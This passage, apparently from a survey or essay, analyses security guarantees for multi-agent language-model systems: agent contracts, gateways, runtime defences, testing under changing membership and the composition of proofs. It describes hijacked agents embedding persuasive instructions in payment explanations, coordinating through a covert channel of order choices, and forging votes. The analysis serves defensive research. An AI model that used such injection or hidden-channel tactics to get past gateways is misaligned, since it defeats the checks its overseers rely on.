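- an admission bound, which limits how many malicious agents can be present and states how spawned agents count towards it
- a limit on change, which specifies who can alter links, rights and membership, and how fast. Some results also need a minimum, as joint robustness does when it requires useful links to recur
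- a contract for each agent, which states what the agent guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions.

A contract for W1 might require each of its payment requests to refer to a genuine purchase order and contain no instructions from outside the company. Nobody has proved a contract like this for a language model itself. The methods above need a manageable description of an agent's states and rules, but a language model accepts almost any text and computes its answer from billions of numbers.

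Tests can estimate how often a model breaks its contract, but a low rate is not enough to prove a system safe for every number of agents. If one message in 10,000 breaks the contract, and these failures are independent, a system that sends 10,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one failure. That chance approaches 100% as the system grows and sends more messages. An attacker will also look for inputs that make failure more likely.

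### What a gateway can enforce

One reply is that the model does not have to satisfy the contract if an ordinary program enforces it. This program, a gateway, sits between the model and everything else and blocks any message or tool call that breaks the contract. The proof can then treat the model as Byzantine and rely only on the gateway, whose code people can inspect and perhaps verify.

This works for the invariant about the payment agent. Its rules depend on who sends a message, who receives it and which agents have influenced them, so a gateway can enforce them without understanding the text. It can also check a request's amount, supplier and purchase order against the company's records. The tool that rejected invalid approvals in Zhu and colleagues' experiment worked this way.

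Yang and colleagues describe several recent defences that check agents while they run. Maris applies fixed policies to messages and tool calls between agents. SAIGuard predicts how a message would change the system's state and can block it before delivery. Other defences label data so that later checks can identify its source. These defences depend on what they can observe. Maris, for example, relies on all relevant messages and tool calls passing through its checks. Yang and colleagues add that rewritten text, hidden channels and side effects outside the checks remain harder to control.

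A gateway also has to let some text through. Suppose W1's payment request contains a supplier number, an amount, an order number and a short explanation. The gateway can verify the first three, but the explanation may contain an instruction that persuades K to approve a payment it should refuse. W1 is approved, so the invariant allows this message.

The company could remove the explanation, but K may need it to judge unusual requests. Even without the explanation, a hijacked W1 could pass information through its choice of which of 1,000 open orders to submit next. Each choice can carry about ten bits, which two compromised agents could use to coordinate. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which such agents coordinate through harmless-looking messages that follow the protocol, so the agents' agreement no longer counts as independent evidence.

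### Testing with changing membership

Experiments could show whether gateways and admission rules work when agents come and go, but almost all of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited keep membership fixed. All 44 do report or vary which agents take part, and 38 cover communication topology. But ten use deception games or negotiations, and many others use artificial tasks with predefined roles.

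The evaluations also provide little evidence about how trust changes during a run or how a system ends an agent's access. Yang and colleagues recommend testbeds that have persistent memory, outside services, changing membership and agents managed by different organisations. The tests should follow agents from discovery and admission to removal.

Such tests also need suitable comparisons. Of 36 evaluations of effects that have no meaningful single-agent version, only 12 varied the relationship in question, such as by comparing results with and without it. To measure the effect of admitting an agent, for example, a researcher could run a task with and without the newcomer and keep everything else the same.

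Even a good testbed covers only a limited number of agents and changes, but it can test a proof's assumptions, such as whether every message passes through the gateway.

### Why separate guarantees do not simply add up

A system may use one proved method to relay messages, another to vote and a third to delegate rights. The system can still fail even if all three proofs are correct, because each proof relies on something that another part of the system has to provide.

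Suppose seven agents vote by unsigned message and need five votes for a decision. The voting method tolerates two Byzantine members if honest votes arrive unaltered, but the network relays unsigned messages reliably only if at most one agent is Byzantine. Now suppose two members are Byzantine and the honest members split three to two between conflicting proposals. The Byzantine members vote for both, so one proposal gets five votes and the other gets four. They can also forge an honest member's vote for the second proposal by sending copies that seem to have come through separate relays. An agent that accepts the forgery counts five votes for that proposal, so the group can make two contradictory decisions. The combined system therefore tolerates only one Byzantine member.

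Delegation can invalidate the same proof if it gives a member the right to spawn agents that can vote.

Guarantees can also conflict. Suppose W1 can reach the checker only through W3. A relaying theorem allows this if W1 signs its requests and W3 is honest, but the invariant forbids it because W3 is not approved. The company could let W3 pass on text signed by approved agents, but W3 could still influence payments by choosing which requests to deliver and when.

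Some dependencies are circular. Relaying needs a correct list of members, the members change the list by voting, and the votes travel through relays. For safety properties, a designer may be able to break the circle by dividing time into periods and having the members of each period choose those of the next. A proof can then show that no period is the first to violate the property. This does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen, because the relays may be waiting for a new member to restore a broken route while the votes to admit that member cannot arrive without that route.

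A proof for the whole system therefore needs one set of assumptions and one invariant that covers the members, messages, votes and rights. The invariant for MongoDB's protocol covers only membership changes and the log. None of the proofs discussed here covers relaying, voting and delegation together in an open system with Byzantine agents.
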